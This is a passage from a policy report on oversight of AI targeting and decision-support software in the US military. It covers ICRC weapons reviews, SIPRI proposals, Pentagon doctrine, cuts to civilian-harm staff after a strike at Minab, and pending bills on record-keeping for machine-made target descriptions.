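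The ICRC wants some of these programs reviewed. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it considers software built into a weapon platform a "means" of warfare, and software that influences how forces use weapons a "method". This reading classifies software by its effect. A force that adopts a program to decide which buildings its analysts look at has changed how it fights, even though its bombs are the same.

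It is difficult to decide which tools to review as new methods of warfare. Maps, weather forecasts and the MIDB database also influence how forces use weapons, and nobody reviews every map update. One workable limit would be to review software that identifies, describes or ranks possible targets, or estimates the harm from attacking them, and to leave out general tools until staff want to use them for that work. A chatbot the Pentagon bought for office letters would then need a review before anyone used it to summarise target folders.

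Even if states accepted the ICRC's reading, reviews might achieve less than their supporters hope. A depot detector is not unlawful in itself, so most reviews would probably end in conditional approval. The conditions would be the useful part, since lawyers could, for example, approve the detector only for terrain on which testers have measured its errors and require a new review after a major update. But a review before adoption examines the software, and at Minab the fault was in a database entry. No review of Maven would have found it unless the reviewers had also asked how the software would handle old data. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders could not tell whether a state had done one properly.

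### Proposals from SIPRI and the Red Cross

Blanchard and Bruun, the SIPRI researchers, set out three ways for states to deal with decision support internationally.

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to the talks on autonomous weapons | Uses a decade of experience with human control | Covers only a narrow group of systems, or overloads the talks |
| Start a separate process | Can deal with data, human rights and lessons from civilian AI | Takes time and money, and may produce rules that conflict |
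| Have no specific process | Keeps discussion of military AI flexible | Produces principles too general to reduce particular risks |

They think the similarities and differences between the two kinds of system could justify any of these options, and that the choice will depend on political will. They therefore recommend only that states consider whether they need a dedicated process, build on what they have learned from the weapons talks, and fund research on the gaps. For tracing outputs, a small expert group with one narrow task could avoid some of the second option's drawbacks. It could, for example, agree what information must accompany an AI output about a target when allies share it. Allies need to agree on this anyway, because corrections can't reach their files without common identifiers.

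The ICRC concentrates on how forces design and use the software. In its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, it accepts that software can help commanders consider more of the available information. But it thinks forces are unlikely to satisfy the law if they rely on a single output to judge whether an object is a military objective. It urges particular caution with tools that predict events or recommend a course of action, partly because a complex system may merge steps that people used to carry out separately, leaving the user able only to accept or reject the result.

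The ICRC proposes that users be able to understand and challenge an output, check it against another source and have enough time to deliberate. An inspector could test whether staff checked an output by asking which other source they used, provided the records show that the two sources don't share an origin. The requirement for enough time is harder to enforce without a specified minimum. The ICRC points out that military guidance already recognises slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties, so commanders should be familiar with the idea.

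### The UN and REAIM texts

The UN General Assembly has addressed military AI more broadly than the Geneva group. Its resolution 79/239 of December 2024 covers all AI in the military domain, including decision support, and affirms that international law applies to it. A follow-up resolution a year later provided for informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026. Neither resolution binds states or sets out what a targeting record should contain.

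Support for the REAIM texts has shrunk. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, which contains commitments on human responsibility, testing, training and clear chains of command. China did not endorse it, nor did the United States, which had endorsed the Seoul blueprint. The states with the most advanced targeting software have therefore largely not endorsed the newest text, though the 35 that did could still use it to set conditions for sharing intelligence.

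### American policy in 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than deploying imperfect systems. One of its main projects is a network of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for battle management and decision support. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee in May that the approach behind Maven was at the core of the strategy. He said the number of users had quadrupled, daily AI data use had grown eightfold, and coordinating targeting in the Middle East now took hours instead of weeks. None of these figures measures how many target descriptions were correct.

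The Pentagon also revised its joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the text, which is unclassified but unpublished, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also has more material on reducing civilian harm. It warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, though it doesn't supply them.

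The chapter is about the future, and officials insist that present practice is different. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Vice President J.D. Vance told Air Force graduates in May that military personnel must keep the final say, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*. An attack on the warehouse would be consistent with both statements as long as an officer approved it, even if every description in the folder came from one detector.

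In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, the Argentine outlet Formosa Deportiva's version of the Bloomberg story. That put the deadline in early September. An update that covered only weapons would still exclude most target-development software.

The Pentagon has been stricter about computer code. An instruction in force since 8 September requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction classes AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety. It covers how developers build software, so it doesn't apply to a finished program's description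 of a building. But it shows that the department can write a specific traceability rule, and the same approach would suit machine-written target descriptions.

### Fewer people to check for civilian harm

The Pentagon cut the staff who study civilian harm while AI use grew. Congress had mandated a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2022. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the wider programme called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack, and for specialists to work inside targeting teams.

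The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, a cut of 78 per cent, according to an unreleased Pentagon document reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Former and current personnel put the cut to the whole civilian-protection mission at about 90 per cent, according to *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (Salon, 2026), republished from ProPublica. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

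The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant can help the centre's nine staff read reports faster, but it can't recover reports that weren't kept. Losing the database may matter more for AI than losing staff, because testers need confirmed cases to work out how often a system's flags are wrong. Reports of civilian deaths are one of the few ways a force learns that a target was not what its file described.

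Wes Bryant, who led the centre's harm assessments until the cuts, believes the Pentagon kept a small part of it so that it could claim to be following the law. He lost his job there and is a critic of Hegseth, but the staffing figures come from a Pentagon document. If he is right, legally requiring an office offers little protection when the department can decide how many people work in it and what they may examine.

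### What Congress has done

Congress has passed one binding measure that bears on targeting software, though it is aimed at intelligence agencies. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes the relevant sections of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Agency heads must track and evaluate how well their AI performs, including its safety, lawfulness and transparency, and develop testing standards for widely available commercial models. The duty should cover Maven's vision models, whether or not they count as weapons, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs them. Toh calls the framework threadbare, and criteria such as "efficacy" mean little until someone defines how to measure them. The provisions also concern a system's overall performance and don't require a record for each output.

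Senator Adam Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act in June 2026. The bill would require the Pentagon to document how it made decisions and selected targets so that reviewers could examine them after an attack, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. It would also require a new review whenever a system's AI changed significantly, and protect staff who report errors or misuse.

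However, the bill covers force "involving autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons systems that use AI". At Minab, the AI was in the planning software, and the weapon was a cruise missile flying to coordinates that people had given it. Pentagon lawyers could reasonably conclude that the bill's record-keeping duty would not have applied. The bill would close this gap if it covered any attack for which AI helped to identify, describe or rank the target.

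Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI, and Senator Elissa Slotkin's would ban lethal strikes by autonomous systems without human authorisation. Both focus more on the final authorisation than on the file that leads to it. As MeriTalk describes them, none of the three bills would require the Pentagon to report civilian harm.

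Lawmakers have had to request that information by letter. In July, ten Democrats led by Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Hegseth 20 questions about the civilian-protection programme, including its current staffing and funding. They cited the Pentagon's inspector general, who had found protection efforts largely "inactive", and asked why the department had not cooperated with that inquiry. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department would reply to the lawmakers directly. In September, Democratic lawmakers wrote again, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that this may have led to faulty operations, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026).

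The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing of 16 September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision support systems first among the technologies changing military behaviour and names accountability and the loss of human control as concerns. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio reported that witnesses at the hearing questioned whether human approval ensures control. Nobody from the Pentagon or a software company was on the witness list, so members could not question the people who hold the logs. The commission, co-chaired by a Democrat and a Republican, can publicise a problem but cannot send bills to the House floor.

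### Why governments resist binding duties

Secrecy is an understandable objection to explaining and tracing AI outputs. Sullivan, who wants more explainable systems, accepts that details of how targeting software works will rightly stay classified. A force can still show classified records to inspectors with security clearances, but this works only if the department cooperates with its inspectors.

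Officials also value speed, as Stanley's testimony shows. A compulsory wait before each attack could let a target move before a force can strike it. Logging the date of an image or the version of a model takes almost no time, so this objection is much stronger against mandatory human review than against mandatory records. It is also weaker for fixed buildings, the kind of target at issue in Minab.

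Military advantage is the hardest objection to answer at the international level. The April doctrine and Michael's testimony both cite what rivals are building, and a government that limits itself can't be sure that others will do the same. A treaty on targeting records would be very difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state could keep one set of logs for inspectors and another for its staff. States are unlikely to agree to such a treaty soon.

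A national law doesn't depend on rivals' behaviour in the same way, because much of the benefit goes to the force that keeps the records. That force wastes fewer munitions on the wrong buildings and can correct a faulty file before the next attack. Retired general Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, argued that every innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies. The figure is a rule of thumb, but it is a military reason for caution.

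Michael gave another reason to prefer policy to law when he told senators that rules on autonomy would have to change more often than in the past. A statute that prescribed a particular test for today's models could be obsolete within a year. A legal requirement to keep the source, date, model version and approval for every machine-made claim about a target would stay useful longer, because those facts will matter whatever software comes next.
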